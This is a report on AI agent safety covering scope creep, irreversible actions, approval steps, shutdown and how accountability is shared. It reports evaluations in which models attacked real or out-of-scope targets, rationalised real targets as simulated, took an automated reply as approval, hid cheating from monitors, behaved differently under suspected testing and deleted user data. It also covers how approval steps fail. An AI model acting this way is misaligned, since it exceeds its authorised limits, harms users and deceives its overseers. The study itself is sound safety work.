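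The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. When they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked no less often. It wrongly argued that real targets were simulated, but never made the opposite mistake. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning".

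This result counts against treating scope creep purely as a lack of information. An agent could learn from a clarifying question that the card in the old email belongs to the user's partner. The question wouldn't help if the agent already knew that and paid with the card anyway.

It also exposes a limit in OpenAI's 2023 vocabulary, under which the agent with the borrowed card does well on user-alignment because it pursues the goal its user specified. AISI (2026), in a post about the Mythos 5 investigation, uses "alignment" for whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits people have given it.

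Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies, but it was especially prominent in Mythos 5. Anthropic did its own analysis and told reporters that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. The company agreed that the underlying failures were not necessarily specific to cybersecurity.

### Two tests with opposite results

In September 2026 AISI published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run before the model's public release. The cyber classifiers were again off, but this time language models simulated the entire environment, so no action could reach a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than either earlier OpenAI model tested. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks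 despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

AISI then told Astra explicitly that it could act only on certain local systems named in its instructions. Help Net Security reports that the model still occasionally completed such attacks. Some of its behaviour may therefore have come from underspecification, as Chan and colleagues would expect, but clearer instructions did not stop all of it.

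Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked, yet they attacked less. A clarifying question protects the user only if a person answers it and the agent doesn't treat a vague answer as a yes.

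OpenAI had run its own test, in which the two models ranked in the opposite order. Drawing on the Hugging Face break-in, the company gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra in 0%.

The results may differ partly because the tests counted different things. AISI's percentages would not include attacks that a weaker model tried but lacked the skill to complete. Skill can't explain the whole reversal, because AISI found that Astra also engaged in more unsanctioned activity generally.

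After the launch, the AI publication Transformer quoted Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, as saying he was not encouraged to see specific kinds of misbehaviour fall from a high rate to about zero. It looked to him as if OpenAI had papered over particular problems without changing what drives them. That would fit a model that does perfectly on a test built around one incident and badly on a test built around others. This is a conjecture, since a model that had really improved would also show almost no misbehaviour on OpenAI's test.

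A result of 0% also leaves room for error. If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent trials, its true rate of misbehavior could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*, or 3% after a hundred trials. And the rate applies only to the conditions tested. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) gives a privacy example from published figures for GPT-4, an older model. It disclosed personal data in 0% of trials under a plain request, 51% after one example of a model disclosing such data, and 84% after three. The taxonomy grades a system by its worst result instead of its average, because an average would hide how quickly the protection fails. By that standard, AISI's figure for Astra would count for more than OpenAI's.

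In both tests, a model may behave differently when it suspects a simulation. AISI names this as the main limitation of its results, and OpenAI acknowledges a similar limitation in its own alignment tests. The suspicion could make a model behave better because it thinks somebody is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. After their work on Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

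### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI suspended the launch of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report on AISI's test. The report links the decision to the attacks AISI found and to concern that safeguards may not be enough for future models.

If this second-hand account is right, OpenAI treated the risk of out-of-scope attacks as a reason to hold back a release.

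OpenAI has since released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*, a Turkish news report. The company said it had added stricter safeguards against high-risk help with cyberattacks. Those safeguards mainly address what users ask for, so they don't show whether the model keeps to the task when the request is harmless.

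### Ordinary work

Most people will never ask an agent to break into a simulated network, and there is less evidence about ordinary requests. The closest is OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many of the more serious flags as Sol. That ratio doesn't show how often either model was flagged, since the counts could be ten and 20 or 1,000 and 2,000. The flags also cover more than scope creep, because OpenAI's severity scale includes deception.

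The AutoElicit experiments and OpenAI's test for destructive actions don't supply a typical rate either, because both set out to provoke harm.

Asking agents to report their own out-of-scope actions isn't a reliable way to catch them. In July 2026, AISI described its monitoring of "cheating", its term for out-of-scope actions during an evaluation. Every model it had tested for this behaviour attempted it. The models didn't reliably admit to it when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

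Measuring the rate of scope creep would require taking a random sample of real requests, comparing the agent's actions with each one, and finding out which extra actions the users minded. The result would depend heavily on the definition. If an agent did something extra in 80 requests out of 1,000, and users were glad of it in 70 of those, the rate of scope creep would be 8% and the rate of unwanted scope creep 1%. A company that trained its agent to reduce the 8% might mostly remove actions that users welcomed, such as the grocery shop refund.

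## Irreversible actions

An agent's unwanted extra action does less harm if somebody can undo it. In the shopping example, the user loses a few minutes if the shop cancels the $48 delivery membership on request, and the full $48 if the shop refuses.

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would take effort or money out of proportion to the task. How irreversible it is depends on who can undo the effects, how much effort or money they would need, and how soon they would have to start.

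| Action | Who can undo it | Cost of undoing it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email to the wrong person | The sender, if the mail service delays sending | None | Usually seconds |
| Deleting a file that has a backup | Anyone with access to the backup | A few minutes, plus any work since the last backup | Until a newer backup replaces it |
| Paying a shop | The shop, or sometimes the bank | A fee or a dispute | Often days or weeks |
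| Disclosing a secret | Nobody, though the owner can replace a password | Depends on the secret | Before someone uses it |

A user can restore a deleted file without anyone's consent, but a refund depends on the shop or the bank. Disclosed secrets are the hardest to classify. If an agent emails a password to a stranger, the owner can make it useless by changing it, but a patient can't change a disclosed medical diagnosis. Both disclosures involve sending information, so software that classifies actions only as sending, deleting or paying can judge reversibility only roughly.

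The time limit matters because people have to notice a mistake before they can correct it, and somebody who reads card statements once a month will usually miss a 24-hour refund window. In the cheesecake case, the user could have got a refund at first but noticed too late.

Irreversibility is also different from severity. Baking a cake with the wrong flour can't be undone, but the mistake hardly matters. If an agent turns on password login, turning it off again takes a minute, but an attacker may have used it in the meantime.

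### Measuring side effects

AI researchers studied this problem before language-model agents existed, under the name "negative side effects". In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagine a robot that has to move a box across a room. Its reward depends only on the box, so if a vase stands in the way, the robot has no reason to avoid knocking it over. Nobody could list every object the robot should leave alone, so the paper considers a general penalty for changing the environment. But if the penalty applied to every change, the robot would also have a reason to stop people from changing things.

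Krakovna and colleagues proposed a more selective penalty in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It applies only when a change makes other states of the world harder to reach. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the ease of getting from state *x* to state *y*. In a predictable world this is γⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ is a number slightly below 1. If there is no route, it is zero. The penalty for being in state *s* instead of a baseline state *s*′ is

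*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

where the sum covers every state *y* in the set *S*, and |*S*| is the number of states. In words, take each possible state, work out how much harder it has become to reach, count any improvement as zero, and average the results. The developer multiplies this penalty by a chosen weight and subtracts it from the agent's reward.

Suppose a file can be in its folder, in the bin or erased. The agent can move it between the folder and the bin in one step and erase it from the bin in another. Let γ be 0.9, and let the baseline be the file in its folder. Moving the file to the bin lowers the reachability of the folder from 1 to 0.9, so the penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. Erasing the file lowers the reachability of the folder from 1 to 0 and that of the bin from 0.9 to 0, so the penalty is 1.9/3, or about 0.63, which is 19 times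 as large. If the agent can restore an erased file to its folder from a backup in ten steps, the penalty for erasing it falls to about 0.41.

If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may have a reason to undo its own good work. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive.

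The formula gives sensible results for the file, but it would be hard to use on a shopping agent. It treats all states as equally important, so losing a family photograph can count for no more than losing a temporary file. It also measures only what the agent can still reach, while a user may be able to get a refund by phoning a bank that the agent can't call. And somebody has to define the set of states, which is feasible for the small grid worlds in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments but not for a mailbox and everyone who receives mail from it.

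### A trigger for controls

OpenAI and Microsoft instead judge actions by type. Their frameworks mostly use irreversibility to decide which precautions an action needs, and seldom to define a category of harm.

Shavit and colleagues write that some decisions, such as large, irreversible financial transactions, may be too important to delegate even if the chance of error is small. The user should have to authorise these first. For actions that are easier to reverse, a log that the user can read afterwards may be enough.

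OpenAI graded tasks and actions for Operator, its web-browsing agent, by the harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. Operator is supposed to ask for confirmation before it completes a purchase, sends an email or deletes a calendar event. OpenAI blocked it from trading stocks and trained it to refuse other high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions. On email sites, Operator pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page.

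Microsoft's 2026 revision bases approval requirements on both an action's reversibility and its "blast radius", the extent of the damage. Deleting a whole table may be as permanent as deleting one record, but it affects far more people. Microsoft mentions reversibility only in its precautions, and none of its seven new failure modes depends on it. The five harmful outcomes in the framework from Singapore's IMDA don't depend on it either. The framework classifies an agent's deletion of a company's live code as a disruption, whether or not the company has a backup.

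OpenAI's later category of data-destructive actions is closer to a class of irreversible harm, but it covers only one kind of loss, and some deleted data can be recovered.

Using irreversibility as a trigger makes sense because a deployer can often judge it in advance. A deployer can't know whether an agent will misread a request, but can see that a tool that permanently deletes files is more dangerous than one that moves them to a bin. The drawback is that incident records may not show whether the victims recovered. Two companies could each report ten disruptions even though one restored everything within an hour and the other permanently lost ten databases.

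### Operator's thirteen errors

OpenAI did count reversible and irreversible mistakes separately in one small test. Before releasing Operator in January 2025, it ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. OpenAI found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. It described the other five as to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

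- one email to the wrong recipient
- two cases in which the agent wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk
- one reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- one wrong item in a food delivery order

Some of these five mistakes are serious but reversible in some circumstances, so calling them all irreversible would overstate the result. The user can correct the reminder until the day of the missed dose, and may be able to cancel the food order until the kitchen starts cooking. Putting labels back on emails is easy, but only if somebody knows which emails had them. The misdirected email is the clearest case of an action the user can't undo.

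The sample is also small. Even if the prompts were typical of real use, five cases in 100 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11% for the true rate.

OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. If the reduction applied equally to all 13 errors, about one task in 200 would still have led to one of the more serious mistakes. In a separate test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it, on average. OpenAI (2025) reported that a new version of Operator in May 2025 asked in 94% of cases, including all the financial transactions in the test set.

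An agent could score 100% on this measure by asking before every action, because the measure doesn't count unnecessary requests. It also doesn't test whether users notice the mistake when the agent asks.

Operator sometimes fails to request confirmation because the model itself has to identify when it is needed. Microsoft recommends making approval requests "deterministic", meaning the software always triggers them under set conditions. Its testers had found ways to exploit agents that requested approval only some of the time. A fixed trigger is easy to add to a tool that only makes payments, but harder to add to an agent that uses ordinary web pages, where a purchase and a search may both be a click on a button.

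### When an approval step pays

An approval step is worthwhile when *e* × *L* × *k* is greater than *c*, where *e* is the probability that the action is an error, *L* is the loss if it is, *k* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *c* is the cost of the review. An agent asks a clarifying question only when it is unsure of its guess, but a fixed approval step applies even when the agent is confidently wrong.

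Suppose an agent buys the wrong plane ticket in 0.5% of purchases, a ticket costs $1,200, and reviewing a purchase before approving it takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time. Without a review, the expected loss is $6 per purchase. A user who catches 90% of the errors saves $5.40 per purchase on average, so the review is worthwhile. A user who catches only 5% saves 30 cents, less than the review costs. The break-even point is a catch rate of about 8%.

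A reversible purchase has a lower *L*, the average loss from a wrong ticket. If the airline gives refunds within a day for a $50 fee, and the user notices the error in time in 80% of cases, *L* falls to $280. The expected loss per purchase is then $1.40, and the review saves more than it costs only if the user catches more than 36% of the errors.

A user who approves purchases without reading them will spend much less than 50 cents' worth of time on each. If a quick click costs two cents, even a 5% catch rate makes the approval step worthwhile, but it only reduces the expected loss from $6 to $5.70. An approval step can therefore pass this cost-benefit test and still give very little protection.

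### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests may stop examining them, which researchers call approval fatigue or consent fatigue. If an agent makes mistakes in 0.5% of its actions, a user sees 199 correct actions for every wrong one, and so has little reason to expect the next request to be a mistake. Shavit and colleagues warn that users who have to approve many decisions have less time to consider each one properly.

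Under the formula, extra approval steps can make users worse off. Suppose a user reviews ten flight purchases a month and catches 90% of the errors. The reviews save $54 and cost $5. The deployer then requires approval for another 490 minor actions, each with the same error rate and a possible loss of $2. If the user starts clicking through all 500 requests and catches only 5% of the errors, the savings fall to about $3.25 while the clicks, at two cents each, cost $10, turning a monthly gain of $49 into a loss of nearly $7.

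I chose the two catch rates for illustration, and the real effect of extra requests is less certain. Microsoft's testers exploited consent fatigue while acting as attackers. But an ordinary agent may send too many requests without anyone intending it, and few studies have measured how well users review requests in that situation.

The proposed remedies have drawbacks. Shavit and colleagues raise the possibility of a minimum review time for high-stakes actions, which would slow careful users as well as careless ones. Microsoft recommends breaking a compound action into its parts before asking for approval. This lets a user see that "finish the booking" includes a payment, but it gives them more to read. Asking less often about actions that are easy to reverse avoids this conflict, because it saves the user's attention for actions that are hard to reverse.

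### How developers oversee agents

The closest evidence from ordinary work comes from software development. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, all but one of whom used software agents several times a week.

The developers set limits before a task, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the results afterwards, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. One reason may be that they had already divided the work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly. Some relied heavily on limits, and one of them kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others used the default settings.

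Reviewing the code afterwards was demanding because there was a lot of it and the developers had not written it themselves. An agent asked to fix one problem might also change other parts, so they felt they had to review everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of its work, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed for obvious problems. They tended to trust the agent when they worked with unfamiliar technology. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier, after checking that every line looked reasonable.

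Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas particularly weakens approval steps. People often delegate a task because they don't know how to do it, which also makes them less likely to recognise a bad action when the agent asks them to approve it.

One of the developers insisted on reading and approving every line of code for serious projects, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. This supports reserving approval for consequential actions, since at least some users already divide their attention this way.

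The study did not measure how often developers missed errors, so it can't supply a value for *k*, and it did not examine approval requests specifically. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. A mistake missed in code review is also easier to undo than a mistaken payment, because developers can usually return to an earlier version.

### Harm from many small acts

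Approval steps depend on somebody recognising an action as important, so they don't work for the systemic, delayed harms that Chan and colleagues describe, such as rising rents.

Suppose an algorithm recommends raising the rent on each of 100,000 flats by $15 a month. A landlord who has to approve each increase sees a modest change and probably accepts it. Together the tenants pay an extra $18 million a year. A court could order the landlords to return the money, but tenants who had already moved away would not get their homes back.

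Closer attention from the reviewers would not solve this. The landlord does not see the increase as an error and gains from it, while the tenants bear the loss. In the formula for approval steps, *e* and *L* are both close to zero for the person who makes the decision.

Microsoft's testers exploited a smaller version of the same weakness by leading agents through steps that didn't clearly need review on their own but led to a result that did. An approval step could catch this if the software added up related actions, for example by requesting approval once an agent has spent more than $100 in a day. A daily total for one agent would still miss harm that many landlords cause by using the same algorithm.

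### Logs, shutdown and fallback

Logging an agent's actions takes less of the user's time than requiring the user to approve them. Shavit and colleagues recommend a log because it lets users see many more actions without slowing the agent much, and they suggest including the agent's reasoning for context.

A log needs to record the state before an action to help undo it. A user can see from "Removed labels from 300 emails" that something went wrong, but software needs a list of the old labels to put them back. The user also has to read the log while the action can still be reversed, so a deployer could send an immediate notice for a purchase with a one-day refund period and leave routine file moves for a weekly summary.

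Shavit and colleagues say that a user should always be able to shut an agent down, or to stop only one kind of action, for instance by withdrawing the agent's access to payment details. The user should have the same control over any sub-agents the agent has started, and the agent should not be able to interfere.

However, stopping an agent halfway through a task can do harm. In the white paper's example, an agent is arranging a meeting of five people and has sent two invitations when somebody shuts it down. Two people now expect a meeting that the other three know nothing about. Shavit and colleagues propose that the agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as launching a script that will tell anyone already invited that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not take place.

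The agent has to prepare the script before it stops. The script also helps if the agent crashes or loses its internet connection, provided it runs somewhere else. It can't fully undo the invitations, since the two guests may already have rearranged their day, but it limits the damage.

The order of steps can reduce the need for a fallback. Suppose an agent is switching its user to a new insurance policy. If it cancels the old policy first and someone stops it there, the user is uninsured. If it buys the new policy first, an interruption leaves the user paying for two policies, which is usually less serious.

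More complex tasks are harder to make safe in this way. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable fallback might itself need to be an agent, which could make its own mistakes. They also note that shutting down an agent that is helping in a life-threatening emergency may do more harm than good. If society came to depend on agents as it does on the electricity grid, it might be impossible to switch them off without serious harm, and the decision to rely on them would also be hard to reverse.

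Restarting an agent after a shutdown can also cause problems. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that giving a misdirected agent better context did not correct it, so he had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. This works well enough for code, but a scheduling agent that restarts without a record of what it has sent may invite the same people twice.

A shutdown can come too late to prevent damage. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol wiped the wrong virtual machines and may have destroyed work before the user objected.

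### Newer tests of destructive actions

Since Operator, OpenAI has moved from counting mistakes on ordinary prompts to using its destructive-actions test. Avoiding damage and undoing it are separate skills. bayesiansapien's *GPT-5.5* (2026), a second-hand summary of the launch, reports that the model scored 0.90 on avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.86. It scored 0.52, up from 0.18, on "perfect reversion", undoing its own changes without destroying the user's work. If the second score is a share of test runs, GPT-5.5 failed to undo its changes cleanly in almost half of them. This matters when a user finds damage and asks the same agent to reverse it.

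OpenAI later reported a slightly lower avoidance score for GPT-5.5, 0.88. It says such comparison values come from recent snapshots of a model, so they may differ slightly from those it published earlier. A two-point change between documents therefore isn't necessarily meaningful.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. In its report on Mythos 5, Anthropic says it still observed that model sometimes taking such actions to achieve a user's goals. The phrase "reckless and destructive" combines the agent's behavior with its consequences, so it doesn't show how many of the actions were irreversible.

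Users encountered the problem outside tests in July 2026. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, records reports of data loss from multiple developers. The Decoder reports that two developers complained of irreversibly deleted files, and that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare. That claim is hard to check without knowing how many people ran the model with full access.

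OpenAI responded by adding safeguards and directing users towards safer permission settings. According to eWeek, the company's system card had already recommended supervising longer coding jobs, because the model could assume that anything not explicitly forbidden was allowed. The developers in the 2025 interviews rarely provided that kind of oversight. Even a user who was watching might not have stopped the deletion of a home directory in time, but a recent backup on another machine would have made most of the files recoverable.

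## Diffuse responsibility for what an agent does

Responsibility is diffuse when several parties could have prevented a harm and none is clearly answerable for it. If nobody can undo the harmful action, somebody has to bear the loss. In the cheesecake case, the user has lost the price of a plane ticket unless another party pays. Shavit and colleagues mention that the four parties who could have prevented the purchase might blame one another. They also mention a worse outcome, in which a party takes the blame for something it could not reasonably have prevented.

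### Cause, blame and liability

"Nobody is responsible for the ticket" can mean that too many parties contributed to single one out, that nobody did anything wrong, or that no court would order anyone to pay. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, though people often confuse them. The engineers who built the airline's payment page helped cause the purchase, but nobody would blame them. A deployer that skipped an obvious check deserves blame, but may owe nothing if its terms of service validly exclude liability. A careful manufacturer can owe compensation for a faulty kettle without deserving blame, because in many countries liability for defective products is strict, meaning that it requires no proof of fault.

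*Accountability in a Computerized Society* (Helen Nissenbaum, 1996) identifies four barriers to holding people accountable when computers are involved. The first, which Nissenbaum calls the problem of "many hands", is that so many people build a system that it is hard to find who was at fault. The second is that programmers treat bugs as inevitable, and therefore as nobody's fault. The third is that people blame the computer, and the fourth is that software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Faulty software, poor testing and the removal of hardware safeguards used in earlier models all contributed. Having so many contributors makes an investigation harder, but some of them may still have been careless.

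Andreas Matthias went further in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), arguing that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. He assumed that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know and control it well enough. A machine that learns from experience changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or live with a gap in responsibility.

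This argument depends on how precisely somebody has to foresee the harm. Any developer could have predicted that an agent with a payment card would sometimes buy the wrong thing, and that is enough to justify a spending limit, even if a developer could hardly have predicted that an agent asked for baking supplies would book a flight to Japan. A responsibility gap is more plausible when an agent does a kind of thing nobody has seen before. Even then, releasing such an unpredictable system may have been unreasonable.

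In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame can fall on the nearest human instead of disappearing, even when that person had little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Much of the blame went to the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand.

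The person closest to an AI agent's action is often the user who clicked "approve". If a deployer sends so many approval requests that users stop reading them, the log still shows that the user authorised the action, which is a good reason not to blame the user alone.

### The comparison with negligent hiring

Chan and colleagues agree with Matthias that a system can produce outcomes its designers did not foresee, but they reject his conclusion. They argue that calling a system agentic describes how it acts and does not shift moral responsibility from humans to the system. They note that a principal can be responsible for an agent's actions, as when employers are liable for negligent hiring after an employee causes harm.

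Chan and colleagues were partly answering critics who call AI agency a myth that hides the human decisions and labour behind a system. They share this concern but argue that people who think AI systems cannot have agency will not recognise when they are giving up their own agency to those systems.

The argument shows that responsibility doesn't move to the machine, but it doesn't show that some human always has it. The comparison with negligent hiring leaves room for a gap, because negligent hiring concerns the employer's own carelessness, such as taking on a driver without checking for convictions. An employer who made proper checks wasn't negligent, even if the driver later causes a crash. The law covers many of these cases with a different rule, *respondeat superior*, which makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful.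 That rule would have supported the paper's conclusion better, at least for liability.

An employee usually has one employer, whereas several parties shape what an agent does. The user chooses the agent, but the deployer chooses the model and writes its standing instructions. The 2025 AI Agent Index showed that a user who wants to check an agent's record before choosing it will often find little information.

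Chan and colleagues also want more than individual accountability. They write that when a system causes harm, its developer is probably blameworthy to some extent, but economic incentives and a company culture of pressing ahead are likely to play significant roles too. Blaming only the developer would leave other developers under the same pressure.

### At least one human entity

Shavit and colleagues reason that a key goal of allocating accountability is to make harms less likely and less severe as efficiently as possible. To make sure that someone always has an incentive to prevent harm, they argue that at least one "human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. This can be a person, a company or another legal entity, but not an AI system alone. To determine which entity is accountable, they suggest that society agree on baseline best practices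 for prudent developers, deployers and users. When an agent causes harm, people could then identify which parties failed to prevent it by departing from those practices.

Nissenbaum had called for clearer standards of care in computing 27 years earlier. Shavit and colleagues distinguish their baseline from the legal standard of care, which determines whether somebody was negligent. They still hope courts, regulators and companies drafting contracts can draw on the baseline.

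In the table below, the middle column follows their account of the cheesecake case, and the last column gives a defence each party might plausibly offer.

| Party | What it could have done | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Made the model more reliable and better at following the user's goals | Nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour, and the deployer connected it to a card |
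| System deployer | Stopped the agent from acting without explicit approval | The user wanted an agent that works unattended |
| User | Refused to let an agent known to be unreliable make purchases | The deployer advertised purchases and did not say how often they go wrong |
| Airline | Required a person to confirm the purchase | The card was valid, and nothing showed that the buyer was an agent |

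All four defences could be true at once. How much each one excuses depends on the setting and on facts missing from the story, such as whether users commonly knew that the agent was unreliable. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes medical diagnoses. In a hospital, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor using it, while for a consumer app sold as a personal diagnostic tool, more may fall on the developer. By the same reasoning, a corporate travel department that uses a purchasing agent should answer for more of the agent's mistakes than a person using one to help bake a cake.

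The baseline would be vaguest for the model developer, because most of the seven practices apply to deployers and users. An investigator checking whether these practices were followed would easily notice a missing approval step, but would have little basis for judging the developer if the model misread the request. The paper also doesn't cover how to divide a role's duties between companies that share it, as OpenAI and an app company do in its scheduling example.

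### When everybody met the baseline

If all four parties followed the agreed practices and the agent bought the ticket anyway, the method for finding the accountable party identifies no one, because nobody departed from the baseline. But the principle still requires someone to be accountable.

This would happen regularly once agents were common. In the earlier illustration, an agent buys the wrong ticket in 0.5% of purchases and a careful user catches 90% of the errors before approving the purchase, so one purchase in 2,000 still goes wrong. A million purchases would produce 500 unwanted tickets and, at $1,200 each, a $600,000 loss for which nobody was at fault.

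One solution is to make a single party pay regardless of fault. The deployer is a natural choice because it could recover the money by adding 60 cents to the price of each purchase. It would also have a financial reason to invent better precautions than the baseline requires, unlike a party that pays only when at fault. Another solution is insurance, because the principle covers only uncompensated harm. An insurer's payment would satisfy it without anyone being accountable, though insured parties may take less care. If nobody arranges either, the user bears the loss.

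A baseline also needs to specify who should act when several parties could. In the same example, the expected loss per purchase is $6, and an approval step that costs 50 cents reduces it to 60 cents. Suppose the airline could run its own check for a dollar, which would also catch 90% of errors. Either precaution alone is well worth the money, but once the approval step is in place, the airline's check would cost a dollar and save only 54 cents. If each party expects the other to act, neither does, and the expected loss stays at $6.

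Shavit and colleagues concede that there was no agreed baseline in 2023. They offer their practices as building blocks, make no strong recommendations on how to structure accountability, and expect that society may need to agree on new practices for each more capable class of systems. Without a baseline, anyone assigning responsibility has to ask what a reasonable party would have done, usually in hindsight. It is still easy to call a deployer careless for giving an agent a payment card with no spending limit and no approval step, even if no written rule forbids it. It is harder to judge a deployer whose approval request described the flight badly.

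### What agent identifiers can settle

Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about its user and other accountable parties. The identifier could also name the underlying model and any certifications it has received. They would keep identifiers optional for many uses to limit surveillance, but a bank or an airline could require one before a high-stakes transaction.

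In the cheesecake case, an identifier could prompt the airline to check with a person before taking payment, but it is less useful afterwards. It traces the act to a user, as the name on the card already does, but can't show whether the model misread the request, the deployer left out a safeguard or the user ignored a warning. A record that names only the user may encourage people to blame the user for everything. The agent's instructions, its permissions and the exact wording of any approval request would be better evidence of each party's share of the fault.

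Criminals would have good reason to forge identifiers. Some victims would also never get a chance to ask for one. For example, if an agent helps a hacker write an attack program, the company the hacker later attacks never interacts with the agent.

IMDA advises organisations to give each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and to record whether the agent acted independently or for a specified person. In Microsoft's example of the personnel agent that dismissed an employee, such a record would show whether the agent acted for the manager who had asked for advice or carried out a general function of the department.

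IMDA acknowledges that existing identity systems have gaps. They are typically designed for one individual per identity, so they work poorly when an agent serves several people with different permissions or creates sub-agents. If a sub-agent's identity is linked only to another agent, an investigator has to trace the links back to a person, and one missing record can stop the trace.

### Singapore's answer

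Under Singapore's framework, IMDA says, organisations that deploy agents and the humans who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. MDDI likewise said in its launch notice that humans are "ultimately accountable". The framework is voluntary, so any legal duty to pay would have to come from other law. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that organisations nevertheless remain legally accountable for their agents' behaviour.

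IMDA recognises that involving many actors can diffuse accountability. Its simplified value chain has six groups: model developers, platform providers, tool providers, companies that build systems or apps, deployers and end users. OpenAI lists three groups. Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework separated platform providers from system builders, which the January version had not done.

IMDA suggests that organisations divide duties among their teams. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and look for weaknesses, and users follow the policies and report problems. PwC Singapore applied this approach to a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use, a risk team advises on controls, an engineering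 team builds and monitors the system, and users must check and approve a draft before using it.

Naming an owner directly addresses the problem of many hands, since somebody has to answer even if a dozen people contributed. PwC's system is an easy case, however, because a professional reads its drafts before relying on them. Most mistakes can do harm only if that person misses them. An agent that makes payments may cause a loss before its owner knows anything has gone wrong.

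IMDA recommends that contracts with outside suppliers set out each side's obligations on matters such as security, performance and data protection. Where a contract leaves gaps, the organisation should reconsider whether the deployment fits its tolerance for risk. Such contracts can divide a loss between companies, but they generally can't take away the rights of people who didn't sign them. The dismissed employee, for instance, can complain to her employer without knowing who built the model, and the employer can then try to recover the cost from its suppliers. This is simpler for the victim, but a small company may find it hard to negotiate good terms with a large AI developer, or even to find out how the developer's agent works.

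IMDA also recommends that organisations check whether human oversight works by monitoring how quickly reviewers respond to approval requests and how often they overrule the agent. If reviewers approve everything within a second, the organisation knows that its approval step isn't working and can hardly blame the last person who approved an action.

### California's ban on one defence

In 2025, the California Legislature passed AB 316, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

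The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Senate's vote, states that no defendant was known to have succeeded with this defence. It cites a Canadian case as an example of a failed attempt. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before the flight, and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

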